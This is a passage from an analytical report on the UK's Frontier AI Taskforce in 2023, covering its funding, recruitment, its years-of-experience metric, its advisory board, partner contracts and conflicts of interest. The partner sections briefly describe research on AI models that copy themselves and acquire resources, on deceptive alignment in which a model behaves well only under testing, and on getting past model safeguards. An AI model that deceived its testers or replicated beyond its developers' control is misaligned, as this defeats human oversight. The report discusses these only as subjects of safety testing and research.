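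In its accounts, DSIT listed the main areas in which it had spent less than planned, down to an underspend of £11.4 million, and none of them concerned AI safety. If DSIT had budgeted the whole £100 million for that year and spent only a small part of it, the underspend should have been large enough to be listed. DSIT more likely spread the money over several years, as Lawrence said, or moved the unspent part elsewhere before the year ended.

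In its April 2024 reply to the Lords committee, the UK government said that it had "invested" £100 million in the AI Safety Institute over the past decade, along with £1.5 billion in computing. The computing figure is close to the total that ministers had announced during 2023, much of it for an exascale machine that nobody had yet built. "Invested" therefore evidently included money that the government had promised but not spent, so the reply does not show that the whole £100 million had been spent.

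The cost of the two-day Bletchley Park summit is much clearer. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology spent £27.7 million on it in 2023–24, according to its reply to a freedom of information request, *Cost of the AI Safety Summit* (2024). That is more than a quarter of the Taskforce's £100 million, though the reply does not connect the two sums.

Donelan told MPs in December that Britain was investing more than any other nation in AI safety. Lawrence had worried in September that people were paying too much attention to "quite a small investment". He estimated that UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of British research, had about £7 billion a year. Quantum technology was to receive £900 million over ten years. Donelan and Lawrence could both be right, because governments had spent very little on AI safety until then. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which had an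 interest in the matter, pointed out that France had put €40 million into open-source AI and €500 million into wider work on language models while the Taskforce was getting started.

### The end of the AI Council

By September 2023 the AI Council no longer existed. In October, Scully (2023) explained in *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce* that its members had reached the end of their terms, which could last up to three years. Scully added that DSIT was setting up a wider group of expert advisers on AI and other subjects, separate from the Taskforce, and had invited the council's members to join. Scully did not answer an MP's question about whether any council members belonged to the Taskforce.

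Ministers appointed no successors when the council members' terms expired, and Camrose explained why more fully in November. The council met every quarter, so officials were always preparing for the next meeting or responding to the last one, and he thought this too slow for AI. He preferred a pool of experts whom the ministry could consult as needed, individually or as a group. DSIT had disbanded the board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, another advisory body, for much the same reasons.

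Stowell had heard that ministers created the Taskforce because the AI Council had failed to alert them to the new technology. Camrose said this was unfair, and the council's December 2022 memo supports him. The memo went to the science minister, according to *AI Council*, a page by the Cambridge research group mlatcl. Lizzie Greenhalgh, a DSIT official, said the council's insights had helped bring about the Taskforce.

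The council could write to a minister as a body, even if nobody had asked for its opinion. Experts in a pool, whom officials consult one at a time, are less likely to do that, though they may well give ministers quicker answers.

### The Lords' doubts about the structure

Research Live's *House of Lords begins large language model inquiry* reported that the Lords committee had put the Taskforce's role and structure on the agenda for the inquiry's first hearing. Harding doubted that Hogarth could design good safeguards if he hired only AI researchers, because she believed the great innovations of modern science came from several disciplines working together. Hogarth replied that he was bringing in national security experts. He said AI companies had been trying to work out what their software meant for national security without the people in government who already understood the subject. He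 admitted that this was only a first step, and said start-ups had taught him that teams that try to do everything at once tend to get nothing done.

Lawrence asked why the Taskforce was not in the Ministry of Defence if national security was its priority. The United States had recently set up an AI task force under its Deputy Secretary of Defense. He also thought Britain should work closely with Canada, which had deep expertise in AI, because the United States could ignore either country acting alone.

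His more general criticism drew on management research into how organisations absorb new ideas. A company can place its specialists in the teams that will use a technology, as Amazon did, so that they understand those teams' problems, or it can gather them in one central group. A central group builds deep expertise quickly but has difficulty spreading it through the rest of the organisation. Lawrence had led a group that suggested projects for the Taskforce, some of which involved working closely with government call centre staff.

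The Taskforce was a central group, which suited the study of dangerous capabilities because that work needed a few specialists to collaborate closely. It was a poor arrangement for improving hospitals or schools, which may be part of why the promised public service pilots never appeared.

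## Building a research team, and how the two progress reports measured it

### Updates for investors

Few people in 2023 had worked on the most advanced AI models, and most of those who had were in well-paid jobs. Hogarth described his attempt to bring some of them into government in two progress reports, on 7 September and 30 October. British ministries normally account for their work in annual reports, which appear months after the year ends. Hogarth borrowed a quicker format from business, where he had worked before. "Effective start-ups send regular updates to investors," he explained in the second report.

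In an update of this kind, a founder tells investors whom the company has hired, what it has built and what help it needs next. Hogarth followed this form closely. He wrote in the first person, called the second report a "blog", and joked in the first that he was still learning to speak "civil service". Taxpayers took the place of investors, but Hogarth was plainly also writing for possible recruits. In the first report he twice asked readers to apply, and in the second he linked to an online form and two job adverts.

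The government's website labels both documents "independent report", which is a little odd because Hogarth chaired the body he was describing. He had complained that AI companies were marking their own homework, and he was doing the same in these reports. This is a minor fault, because MPs and peers could question ministers about the same things, but it is a reason to discount his adjectives. For example, two days before the Bletchley Park summit, he predicted that his team's demonstrations there would be the "most compelling and nuanced" any government had given on the subject.

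In September he said he had set up an advisory board, found the first partner organisations, obtained promises of access to companies' models, and brought in Ollie Ilott as director. He also said he had built a research team with more than 50 years of collective experience. In October he reported 11 partners, two prominent hires, a research programme ready for the summit, and help with the Isambard-AI supercomputer. He said the research team had tripled its capacity and now had 150 years of collective experience.

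Most of this was easy to check because the reports named the partners and senior hires. The years of experience were not easy to check, because Hogarth didn't list the researchers or say how many years each had. He also didn't report how much money he had spent, which real investors would have asked for.

### Competing with the AI companies for staff

In October Hogarth called recruitment the hardest challenge the Taskforce had faced. In June he had found only one frontier AI researcher among DSIT's about 1,500 civil servants. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had the job of advising Donelan on policy, so in practice the Taskforce began with no research team.

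DSIT did have staff working on AI. Sarah Munby, its Permanent Secretary, told MPs that December that about 120 of its staff, by then a little over 2,000, were in teams devoted entirely to the subject, as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) records. Most of them were presumably policy officials. The ministry was short of people who could retrain a language model and find out what it could do.

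Pay was the obvious difficulty. Hogarth told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in September that he was asking people to join the public sector when private employers were offering them ten times the pay. Later figures make this believable, at least for the most sought-after people. The AI Security Institute's job advert *Research Director* gave the usual pay of senior technical staff as £105,000 to £145,000 and placed the job outside the civil service's normal pay framework for digital specialists. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), many of the institute's employees had given up packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies to do what some called a "tour of duty".

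Hogarth thought researchers valued the prestige of the leading companies and how much they could learn there, as well as the pay. A machine learning researcher who moves to a ministry may lose access to the largest computers and newest models, and can fall behind quite quickly. Hogarth therefore promised staff the same resources for safety work they would find at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI. The Taskforce worked on computing with No10 Data Science, a team in the Prime Minister's office, so that Taskforce researchers could start fine-tuning models and doing interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model. Isambard-AI would allow larger experiments, but in October 2023 it had not yet been built.

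Hogarth wrote, "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission." He offered recruits a place in the first team inside a G7 government that could evaluate the risks of frontier models, and a chance to influence how society dealt with them. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's first report, he also appealed to their pride by quoting Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who had said in May that nobody in government could get AI right. Hogarth replied that society needed Schmidt to be wrong.

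The appeal attracted some people with strong job prospects elsewhere, including Jade Leung, who took a large pay cut when she left OpenAI for the British government in October 2023 (Perrigo, 2024, *Jade Leung*). She told Perrigo that decisions about AI should belong to a body that genuinely represented the public, outside the companies developing the models.

Hogarth had to hire quickly as well. He promised "start-up speed", but civil service jobs normally require fair and open competition, which takes time. AI specialists expected to go from application to first day in about a week, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). In 2024 the Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, began letting the Taskforce's successor, now the AI Security Institute, appoint small numbers of specialists without an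 open competition if the roles and interviews met conditions agreed in advance. The Institute's request for this exception suggests that the ordinary rules had been an obstacle. In the Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), Hogarth left readers "to speculate on the difficulties and bureaucracy we've overcome".

Hogarth relied heavily on personal networks. In June he posted a call for staff on Twitter with an online form, and someone unconnected to the Taskforce copied it to the Effective Altruism Forum in a post titled *UK Foundation Model Task Force expression of interest*. The forum's readers include many people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI. In October Hogarth thanked researchers who had been encouraging their contacts to join, and others who had used "their goodwill with company leaders" to help the Taskforce.

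This was a good way to find people who already cared about the problem, but it probably reached few others. The first recruits included people from DeepMind, Microsoft and three AI safety organisations: Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human Compatible AI. These hires help explain why Baroness Harding thought Hogarth was building a team with a single discipline.

Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* reported that the October adverts were for a senior research engineer and a senior software engineer. The research engineer needed excellent knowledge of training, adapting or evaluating the latest models, and the software engineer would build tools for the team when ready-made ones were not good enough. The team needed engineers as well as professors because safety testing involves plenty of ordinary software work.

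### The named researchers and who left

Rajkumar had been an AI researcher at the Montreal research institute Mila and a software engineer at start-ups in San Francisco, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Nitarshan Rajkumar*. He paused his PhD to join DSIT in April 2023. Hogarth wrote, "We need more Nitarshans!" UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reported that when Rajkumar left the civil service in August 2024, he listed the Institute, the summit and the national AI computing programme among the things he had spent two years creating.

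Yarin Gal, who led a machine learning group at Oxford, became Research Director in September 2023 and kept his university post. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge who worked on deep learning and alignment, had the more limited job of helping to plan the research programme before the summit.

Leung had led OpenAI's work on the governance of artificial general intelligence, including safety protocols for its future systems. In October, Hogarth announced the arrival of Leung and Rumman Chowdhury. Chowdhury ran the non-profit Humane Intelligence and had previously led Twitter's machine learning ethics team. She was to work on safety infrastructure and on how to evaluate AI's effects on society.

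Krueger and Chowdhury had both left by February 2024. In his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) said that Krueger was returning to academia and advocacy after six months. Hogarth and Chowdhury had agreed to find "other ways of collaborating", partly so that she could focus on her other projects. He now called her a Research Director, a title he had not used when he announced her appointment in October. It is hard to tell how much work she did for the Taskforce in those three months.

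These departures were not necessarily a failure, since Hogarth had brought Krueger in for the period before the summit and academics often join projects temporarily. But a new organisation suffers when people leave just as they have learned how it works, and the Institute later asked recruits for a research director's post to stay at least 12 months. Hogarth also found well-regarded replacements. In February he announced Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind, and Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford. The AI Security Institute now lists Leung as its vice-chair, but the other four researchers from Hogarth's 2023 reports have left.

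### Three years, fifty years, a hundred and fifty

Hogarth measured the team's growth by the total years its members had spent working on frontier AI. He seemed half-serious about this at first. "If this is our metric for state capacity in frontier AI," he wrote in September, the Taskforce had increased it by an order of magnitude in 11 weeks. In October he said he had promised in the first report to hold the team accountable by tracking the figure, though his original commitment was weaker than that. By February it had become "our core KPI" (key performance indicator).

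The table sets the total beside the number of researchers at roughly the same time.

| Date | Years of experience | Researchers | Average years each |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| September 2023 | over 50 | 10 | about 5 |
| October 2023 | 150 | about 14 | about 11 |
| Early 2024 | 168 | 23 | about 7 |

Hogarth gave the Lords the figure of 10 researchers, a minister gave Parliament a figure of 14 that autumn, and the 23 are the "technical researchers" in Hogarth's third report. The three counts may not all include the same kinds of staff, so the averages are only a rough guide.

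Even so, they make the October total look strange. If four new researchers brought the team from 50 years' experience of frontier AI to 150, they averaged about 25 years each. Hardly anyone could have claimed that much, unless "frontier AI" included work on much older and simpler systems. The team may also have grown between the minister's answer and the progress report, or Hogarth may have counted part-time researchers and people on loan from partners while the minister did not. Hogarth did not publish a definition, so any of these explanations is possible.

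The pattern reversed over the winter, when the team gained about nine researchers but only 18 years of experience, or two years for each added researcher. Hogarth may have been hiring younger people, or the departures of Krueger and Chowdhury may have taken many years off the total. Some of the increase would have happened without any hiring, since 20 people who stay for three months add five years between them.

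The count was also uncertain for individuals. Hogarth credited Irving with eight years in machine learning, but Irving gave himself ten in *Why I joined AISI*. *Reflections on AISI* says he joined in December 2023 but officially started in April 2024, so it is unclear whether the January total of 168 included him. If it did, he accounted for almost half of the winter's growth before he officially started.

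### What the measure rewarded

The total can mislead. Suppose a ministry employs four full-time researchers, each with four years' experience. The team has 16 years of experience and does 20 days of work a week.

Two of them resign. The ministry replaces them with a professor who has 20 years' experience but works only on Fridays. The team's total experience rises to 28 years, and the minister can truthfully announce a 75% increase, but the team now does 11 days of work a week, little more than half as much as before.

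Suppose instead that nobody resigns and the ministry hires four full-time researchers who finished their doctorates a year ago. This doubles the size of the team, but the total rises only from 16 years to 20. A chair who wanted an impressive number would choose the professor. That might be the right choice if the team badly needed someone to direct it, but raising the total would be a bad reason for making it.

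Over a year, either team's total years of experience would grow by the same amount whether its members found serious flaws in every model they tested or waited for access and found nothing. The value of experience also depends on the job. A researcher who had spent the previous two years adapting large language models might have been more useful to the Taskforce than one who had spent twenty years on other kinds of machine learning.

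For these reasons, Hogarth was wrong to write in October that the Taskforce had "tripled the capacity" of its research team, a claim he based on the team's total years of experience. The capacity to examine advanced AI also depends on computers and access to models, which that total does not include.

In October he also wrote that the research team and its partners had published "hundreds of papers at top conferences". This is good evidence that he was hiring and working with capable people. But the Taskforce was about four months old, so nearly all of those papers must have come from earlier jobs, and the count combines papers by the Taskforce's own researchers with papers by staff at other organisations.

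### The case for counting experience

Even so, it was a sensible number to watch in September 2023. Hogarth had led the Taskforce for 11 weeks, and it had no test results to report. It most obviously lacked expertise, which it needed before it could produce worthwhile tests. A plain headcount would have been worse in one important way, because Hogarth could have doubled it by borrowing generalist civil servants from elsewhere in DSIT without bringing the government any closer to testing a model.

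The number probably helped with recruitment too. Good researchers want good colleagues and don't want to be the first to join. When Hogarth and Rajkumar were first hiring in July 2023, one candidate doubted that they would get "someone like Geoffrey Irving". Telling candidates the team already had 50 years of experience was a quick way to reassure them, particularly when many of the researchers were not well known.

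The argument weakened as the team grew. By October the Taskforce had research to show at the summit, and by February the new Institute had started testing models before their release. Hogarth still called years of experience his core measure in February, but he also gave a simpler one, a target of 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of 2024. In May 2024 he no longer gave the total years of experience. He wrote that the Institute had built state capacity and would now deliver "products". He reported test results, free software for running tests, an international survey of the science, and a team of more than 30 technical researchers.

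### Better measures

Counting staff as full-time equivalents would have accounted for the part-time professor's hours, because someone who works one day a week counts as a fifth of a full-time employee. The government used this measure for its Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, a separate unit launched in November 2023. In September 2024, a minister said the unit had the equivalent of 43 full-time staff out of a planned 70 (Trendall, 2024, *AI unit grows to more than 40 staff after move to DSIT*). This figure is less striking than 150 years of experience, but MPs could see from it how close the unit was to its target. Hogarth could have published the same measure for the Taskforce's researchers in 2023, along with the number who had left.

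He could also have reported what the team was able to do. In September, for example, he could have listed the tests he wanted to run on a leading model and said how many his staff could run without help from a partner organisation. A later report could have updated that number and given the time each test took. This would have come much closer to measuring state capacity, and he could have done it without revealing anything secret about the tests.

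Once a body tests models regularly, it can measure its work by the number tested. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reported that the Institute had tested 16 models by January 2025, at least three of them before their public release. This count is a better measure of the work than researchers' years of experience, though it treats a quick test and a thorough one the same. A better measure still would be how often companies fixed something because of the testers' findings, but the Institute often kept its results and the companies' responses private, citing security and intellectual property.

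## Outside expertise: the advisory board and the eleven partner organisations

In September 2023 the Taskforce had ten researchers and eight weeks to prepare for the Bletchley Park summit. Hogarth wanted to present research there on misuse, harm to society and loss of human control, which was far too much for ten people. He therefore appointed an advisory board, and by the end of October the Taskforce also had eleven partner organisations. The advisers and partners had expertise that his staff lacked, but several also had ties to AI companies, to one another or to the government's own purchases of AI. This was awkward because Hogarth had argued that a neutral party should test AI.

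### The argument for a neutral third party

In the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report, Hogarth called for a neutral third party to develop the tests of dangerous abilities, because AI companies have an interest in the results. Five days later he explained to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee what he meant by companies marking their own homework. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it published a "system card" that summarised its safety tests and explained why the company thought the model was fit for release. DeepMind had similarly assessed how people might misuse AlphaFold. Hogarth called these earnest attempts, but he thought the technology was becoming too powerful for the public to depend on companies' own assessments.

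The argument depends on the assumption that even honest people can produce biased tests. A company's testers have to decide which dangers to look for, how hard to push the model and when to stop. If the release date is close, each of these decisions can favour the company without anybody lying. This is plausible, and investors want outside auditors for much the same reason.

It also assumes that outsiders can do the job, which was much less certain in 2023. Ben Brooks of Stability AI told the same hearing that methods for evaluating models were "very underdeveloped", and that some of the work consisted of specialists in different fields "just playing around with these systems". A poor outside test could do more harm than no test, because people would put more trust in a reassuring result from a government.

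In September Hogarth asked only for somebody neutral to develop the tests. A company could in principle run such tests on its own model. It could not choose easy tests, but it could still train its model on them beforehand. By October Hogarth was also asking for rigorous, independent assessment of new models before and after their release.

Independence, neutrality and expertise are different qualities in a tester. Testers are independent of a company if it does not control their work or pay, neutral if they have nothing to gain or lose from the result, and expert if they know how to find what is there. OpenAI's safety staff are expert but not independent. A retired judge would probably be neutral and independent but would not know how to fine-tune a model. A campaigner against AI with a doctorate in machine learning might be expert and take no money from the industry but still hope the model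 does badly.

Independence is the easiest of these to check because it depends mostly on who pays whom. The Taskforce was independent of the AI companies by that test, but it was not strictly neutral because its ministry also wanted the British AI industry to grow.

### The External Advisory Board

Hogarth announced the first seven members of the board on 7 September:

- Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, for his early work on deep learning
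- Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who co-founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and had earlier run a team at OpenAI
- Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency
- Matt Collins, the Deputy National Security Adviser for intelligence, defence and security
- Alex van Someren, the government's Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security and a former venture capitalist
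- Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges
- Matt Clifford, the vice-chair, who also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency

Four of the board's seven members already worked for the state in some way. Keast-Butler, Collins and van Someren were serving officials, and Clifford chaired a public agency and was working for the Prime Minister on the summit. The board was called "external", which evidently meant outside the Taskforce. None of the seven joined from a job at an AI company, although Christiano had previously worked at one.

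Hogarth told the Lords that he thought Bengio, Christiano, Keast-Butler and Collins had never sat on an advisory board together. Bringing them together made sense because an AI researcher can find out whether a model will explain how to write malicious software, but may not know whether every competent criminal can already write it, in which case the model adds little. Intelligence officials have a much better idea of what attackers find difficult, and some of what they know is secret.

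Clifford was both vice-chair of the board and the Prime Minister's joint representative for the AI Safety Summit, which Hogarth presented as a sign of how well the government was coordinating its work. The arrangement was convenient, because the summit was the Taskforce's first real deadline and Clifford knew what both sides needed. But a good adviser sometimes has to tell a chair that the work isn't ready, and this is harder for someone who needs that work for a summit on 1 November.

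According to BusinessCloud, a business news site, the advisory board's members would give evidence-based advice in their own fields and help guide the Taskforce's work. In his reports, Hogarth did not mention the board having any power to approve contracts, choose tests or stop a project. He left the board out of his second progress report, so readers could not tell how often it had met or whether its advice had changed anything.

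Hogarth promised to announce further members "in due course", but he named none in October. On 2 November, when the Taskforce became a permanent body, the government announced in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that the board's members would now advise the Institute. In 2026 the AI Security Institute's website still described an advisory board of "national security and machine learning leaders", but the only member it named was Bengio. By then the Institute's interim director was Adam Beaumont, previously GCHQ's chief AI officer, so it no longer needed a board to keep in touch with the intelligence agencies.

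Baroness Harding noted at the September hearing that the board had no ethicist and nobody from civic society. Hogarth had just cited Britain's handling of fertility treatment and embryo research to show how much a country gains from having scientists in the public sector. Harding reminded him that Dame Mary Warnock, whose report had shaped that policy, was a philosopher, not a biologist.

Hogarth asked for patience because he had been in the job only 11 weeks. He suggested that Stokes-Lampard brought a different point of view, since she knew what it was like when patients arrived having diagnosed themselves with ChatGPT. He also argued that national security was closer to everyday life than it sounded, citing the WannaCry cyberattack, which he said had caused £90 million of damage and shut down processes at more than 80 NHS trusts.

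The example is fair, but it doesn't really answer Harding. A doctor can describe what happens in a surgery, but working out who should bear a new risk and who should decide is a different task. The Taskforce did get some help with social questions, but from a partner organisation, the Collective Intelligence Project, rather than from the board.

### From four partners to eleven

Hogarth and his officials announced partners on three dates. AISI's *First Progress Report*, a short summary on the website of the Taskforce's successor, counts four research partnerships in September. The government added three organisations on 18 October and Hogarth added two more on 30 October, bringing the total to nine. The other two of the eleven are Redwood Research and RAND. In September Hogarth had written only that the Taskforce would be "engaging with" them, but by the end of October he was counting them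 as partners.

"Partner" was a loose term. DSIT was paying some of these organisations under ordinary commercial contracts, one was lending the Taskforce two members of its staff, and others had agreed to help in ways that Hogarth described only vaguely. The government's public registers, Contracts Finder (2023) and Find a Tender, list contracts with four firms.

| Partner | Contract dates in 2023 | Value | Register |
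|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | 24 July to 21 August | £164,700 | Contracts Finder |
| Trail of Bits | 4 to 18 September | £88,000 | Contracts Finder |
| Trail of Bits | 18 September to 30 October | £406,100 | Find a Tender |
| Faculty | 5 September to 3 November | £487,325 | Contracts Finder |
| Gryphon Scientific | 21 September to 20 November | £52,776 | Contracts Finder |
| Advai | 25 September to 20 November | £122,870 | Contracts Finder |

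These contracts were worth about £1.32 million, half of which went to Trail of Bits. That is little more than 1% of the Taskforce's £100 million, and less than 5% of what DSIT spent on the summit. Hogarth did not say in his reports whether the Taskforce was paying the other seven partners, so the full cost may have been higher.

DSIT appears to have been buying research for the summit. The last Trail of Bits contract ended two days before the summit opened, and Faculty's ended the day after it closed. DSIT's notice of the Faculty contract also linked to the summit's web page.

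### September: ARC Evals, Trail of Bits and two non-profits

ARC Evals was the evaluation team at Christiano's organisation, ARC, and is now a separate non-profit called METR. It studied whether frontier models could cause a catastrophe. ARC Evals had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test some of their models for "autonomous replication and adaptation" before release. A model with this ability could, without human help, copy itself to other computers, find the money or computing power to keep running, and change its approach when it met obstacles.

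The Taskforce wanted ARC Evals to help it assess risks "just beyond the frontier" before the summit, meaning dangers that the models of 2023 might not yet pose but their successors could. Hogarth promised to work closely with the team, but did not explain the terms.

Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm in New York, had much clearer terms. It started work on 24 July, five weeks after the government named Hogarth as chair and six weeks before he announced the partnership. Its first job was to develop structured tests of what foundation models could do in cybersecurity. By September the work was titled "Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security", according to DSIT's *Framework Award Form*. Legally, the relationship was a series of short contracts, though Hogarth called it a "deep collaboration".

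Heidy Khlaaf led the work for Trail of Bits. She specialised in checking software for safety-critical systems, in which a fault can injure or kill people. At OpenAI, she had led the safety evaluation of Codex, a model that writes code. Few engineers who check railway signals or aircraft controls have also worked with language models.

The Collective Intelligence Project is a non-profit that develops new ways for people to govern powerful technology together. Its co-founders, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, joined the Taskforce on secondment, working there temporarily without leaving the project. They helped develop "social evaluations", which are tests of a model's effects on society. In October Hogarth praised the project's research on "publicly sourced constitutions", sets of principles for AI systems that members of the public help to write. A secondment suited this work because the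 Taskforce needed people on site who could influence the design of its tests.

The Center for AI Safety had the vaguest task of the four. It researches AI safety, provides equipment and other support for researchers, and advises policymakers. Hogarth said that its director, Dan Hendrycks, and his team would help the Taskforce to "interface with and enable the broader scientific community" before the summit. This seems to have meant putting officials in touch with researchers, which could well have been useful to a new team with few contacts, but would be hard for an outsider to verify.

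RAND and Redwood Research were at first mentioned only briefly, in the paragraph about ARC Evals. RAND is a large American non-profit that does research for governments, especially on defence, and Redwood is a smaller organisation that researches AI safety. Hogarth named Jeff Alstott and Christopher Mouton as his contacts at RAND. He wrote that both organisations would help in "driving forward this agenda", meaning the assessment of risks beyond the frontier, but in October he gave neither a more specific task.

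### October: Advai, Gryphon Scientific and Faculty

The next three partners were companies contracted to study how far AI could improve people's abilities in specialised fields and how well the safeguards on existing models worked. Officials planned to use the findings in presentations and round-table discussions at the summit, according to *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks* (Dean, 2023).

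The Taskforce hired the British company Advai to research the vulnerabilities of frontier models. Advai looks for ways to make AI systems fail so that their owners can repair or defend them. It had learned to do this mostly in defence work, and Carruthers (2023) writes in *Announcing Advai's selection for the UK Government's Frontier AI Taskforce* that the company had "grown out of UK Ministry of Defence contracts". This background matters because defence customers need to know what a determined enemy could do to a system, while most companies mainly want to know how often it makes mistakes.

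Gryphon Scientific, an American consultancy that specialised in public health and defence against biological attack, studied whether large language models could "drive rapid progress in the life sciences". A model that helps a scientist develop a vaccine faster may also help someone who wants to spread a disease, and Gryphon's expertise made it well placed to consider both possibilities.

The Taskforce asked Faculty to find out how much a large language model could "uplift" a novice with bad intentions, and how much worse the problem might become with future systems. "Uplift" is how much more successful a person is with the model than without it.

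Faculty knew Whitehall much better than most of the partners did. The company, which builds AI software and sells advice on how to use it, had worked with the British government for nearly a decade. It had helped the NHS build an early warning system for COVID-19 and worked with the Home Office on detecting Islamic State propaganda online, as Dean noted. It signed its contract with the Taskforce on 5 September. Two days later Hogarth published his first list of partners, which did not include Faculty, even though its contract was the most valuable DSIT had awarded for the Taskforce by then.

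### 30 October: Apollo Research and OpenMined

Hogarth introduced the last two partners two days before the summit, in the Frontier AI Taskforce's second report. One of them, Apollo Research, studies how large language models behave and what happens inside them. One of its main concerns was deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals during training and testing but has different ones. Ordinary tests of such a model would be misleading because it would behave well during them. Apollo was helping the Taskforce understand how people might lose control of AI systems. Hogarth wrote that the Taskforce had "been working with" Apollo, so the work had begun before he announced it.

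OpenMined is a non-profit that builds free, open-source software for managing access to data, computing power and AI models. The Taskforce wanted its help to build technical infrastructure that governments and research organisations could use for safety research, rather than to study a particular danger. A company may not want to hand over its model, and a government may not want to hand over a secret test, but software can sometimes let them work together without either sharing everything it holds. OpenMined called the arrangement a "strategic partnership".

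### Contracts without a competition

British ministries normally advertise contracts and let suppliers compete for them, but DSIT hired Faculty directly under an exception in the Public Contracts Regulations 2015. The exception applies when there is no competition "for technical reasons". In the official award notice, *AI Safety Research Services*, DSIT said that only Faculty could supply the work. It gave price as the criterion for awarding the contract, although Faculty was the only bidder.

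DSIT also wrote of a "unique capability" when it hired Advai and Trail of Bits, but did not say in the notices what any of these capabilities were. The claim is easy to believe about Trail of Bits, because very few firms had somebody like Khlaaf. It is harder to judge for Faculty. Comparing novices with and without a chatbot is a fairly ordinary experiment, and a university or another consultancy could presumably have run one, given enough time. But the Taskforce was short of time, and if it had opened a competition in September, it might not have chosen a winner until after the summit.

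At least two of the four firms later won more work. In January 2024 DSIT gave Gryphon a contract worth £267,618, and again said that nobody else could supply the service (DSIT, *Analysis and Research to support the UK AISI's AI Safety Programmes*, 2024). An extension in March raised the value to about £392,000 (Contracts Finder, 2024), more than seven times that of Gryphon's contract the previous autumn. In October 2024, Faculty won £298,630 of work on how attackers might get past the safeguards of closed-source models (Contracts Finder, 2024).

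The repeat orders suggest officials were satisfied with what they had bought. They also complicate Hogarth's claim to be building state capacity. The government can learn something important about a model from a Gryphon report, but its own staff may be no better at finding such things out afterwards. Hiring outside experts is probably the right choice for a narrow subject like biological weapons, because even a large institute may not need the same specialists all year. It would be a worse way to obtain skills the Taskforce needed every day, such as getting past a model's safeguards.

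### Overlapping interests

Christiano was on the advisory board while ARC, which he had co-founded, was helping the Taskforce through ARC Evals. He could have used his position to recommend ARC's methods over others, even sincerely, since people who develop a test usually think it is a good one. DSIT's normal conflict-of-interest policy covered all the Taskforce's appointments, so he probably had to declare the connection. But Hogarth did not say whether Christiano stayed out of discussions about ARC.

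This was probably not very harmful, because Hogarth disclosed both Christiano's role at ARC and the partnership with ARC Evals in the same report, and the board had no known say over contracts. The more serious risk was that one small group of researchers would have great influence over which dangers the government looked for. A government that learns about AI risk mainly from people who study autonomous replication will naturally take that danger seriously, and it may give less thought to dangers those researchers haven't studied.

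ARC Evals had also worked with OpenAI and Anthropic, testing their models before release. It could do this only because the companies allowed it, and a company can decline to invite back a tester who embarrasses it. This gave the companies some influence over ARC Evals, though less than an employer has over its staff. The Taskforce also depended on the companies' cooperation, so it could not solve the problem by doing the tests itself.

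Using the same testers has another drawback. If one team helps both the companies and the government design their tests, both sets of tests may miss the same problems. The government would then think it had independently checked the companies' results when it had partly repeated them.

Faculty advised the government on the risks of AI while also selling it AI, and it continued to do both. In August 2025 it won a £1.5 million contract to build trial AI tools for the government's "EU Reset" (Contracts Finder, 2025). Hogarth had also owned shares in Faculty, though his terms of appointment kept him out of procurement decisions about companies in which he had a financial interest.

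It is hard to say which way this would have biased Faculty's research. If it found that language models gave real help to criminals, ministries might become more nervous about buying AI, but they might also order more safety research, which Faculty sold too. The Taskforce had asked about large language models in general, which came mostly from other companies, so Faculty was not assessing its own work. But it hoped to keep the Taskforce as a customer, and a firm in that position may be reluctant to report that the customer's questions were badly chosen.

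Beliefs as well as money can bias a tester. ARC Evals, Apollo and the Center for AI Safety all worked on the most serious dangers of AI, and their staff probably believed that these dangers were real. Some of the Taskforce's own researchers had come from two of its partners, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. A sceptic could reasonably object that these people had as much of a stake in finding danger as the companies had in not finding it.

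The sceptic would have a point, but worried researchers may still make very good testers. Their tests should be ones that could have failed to support their worries and that other people can repeat. If they publish the questions, answers and scoring method, a sceptic can check the results. This is difficult in biology and cybersecurity, where a full account of the test might help an attacker.

### The shortage of qualified people

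The best defence of these choices is that hardly anyone could have met a strict standard of neutrality. In 2023 almost everyone who had tested a frontier model before its release had done so inside an AI company or with a company's permission. If Hogarth had refused to work with anyone who had such ties, he would have lost ARC Evals, Khlaaf and Christiano, and had to rely on people who had never done this kind of testing. Their tests would have been more neutral but probably worse. Hogarth was already struggling to recruit people with the right experience.

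The shortage of machine learning researchers is a good reason to employ experts with conflicts of interest, but it doesn't justify leaving the conflicts unexplained. DSIT didn't need machine learning researchers to list the board members' and partners' connections to AI companies and to one another, and it eventually published such a list for Hogarth. The shortage also doesn't explain the gap that Harding had noticed on the board, because Britain had enough ethicists.

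The variety of Hogarth's partners gave him some protection against bias. A cybersecurity firm, a biological defence consultancy and a non-profit interested in public participation have no obvious common interest in whether a model seems dangerous. If they had all reached the same answer to the same question, it would have been hard to blame the result on any one partner's bias. But the Taskforce mostly gave them different questions, so each partner's mistakes would have been fairly easy to miss.

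## Access to the companies' models

The Taskforce's researchers and partners could examine only what the AI companies let them use. Anyone could already put questions to GPT-4 by paying for a ChatGPT subscription, but the government asked for more access than that.

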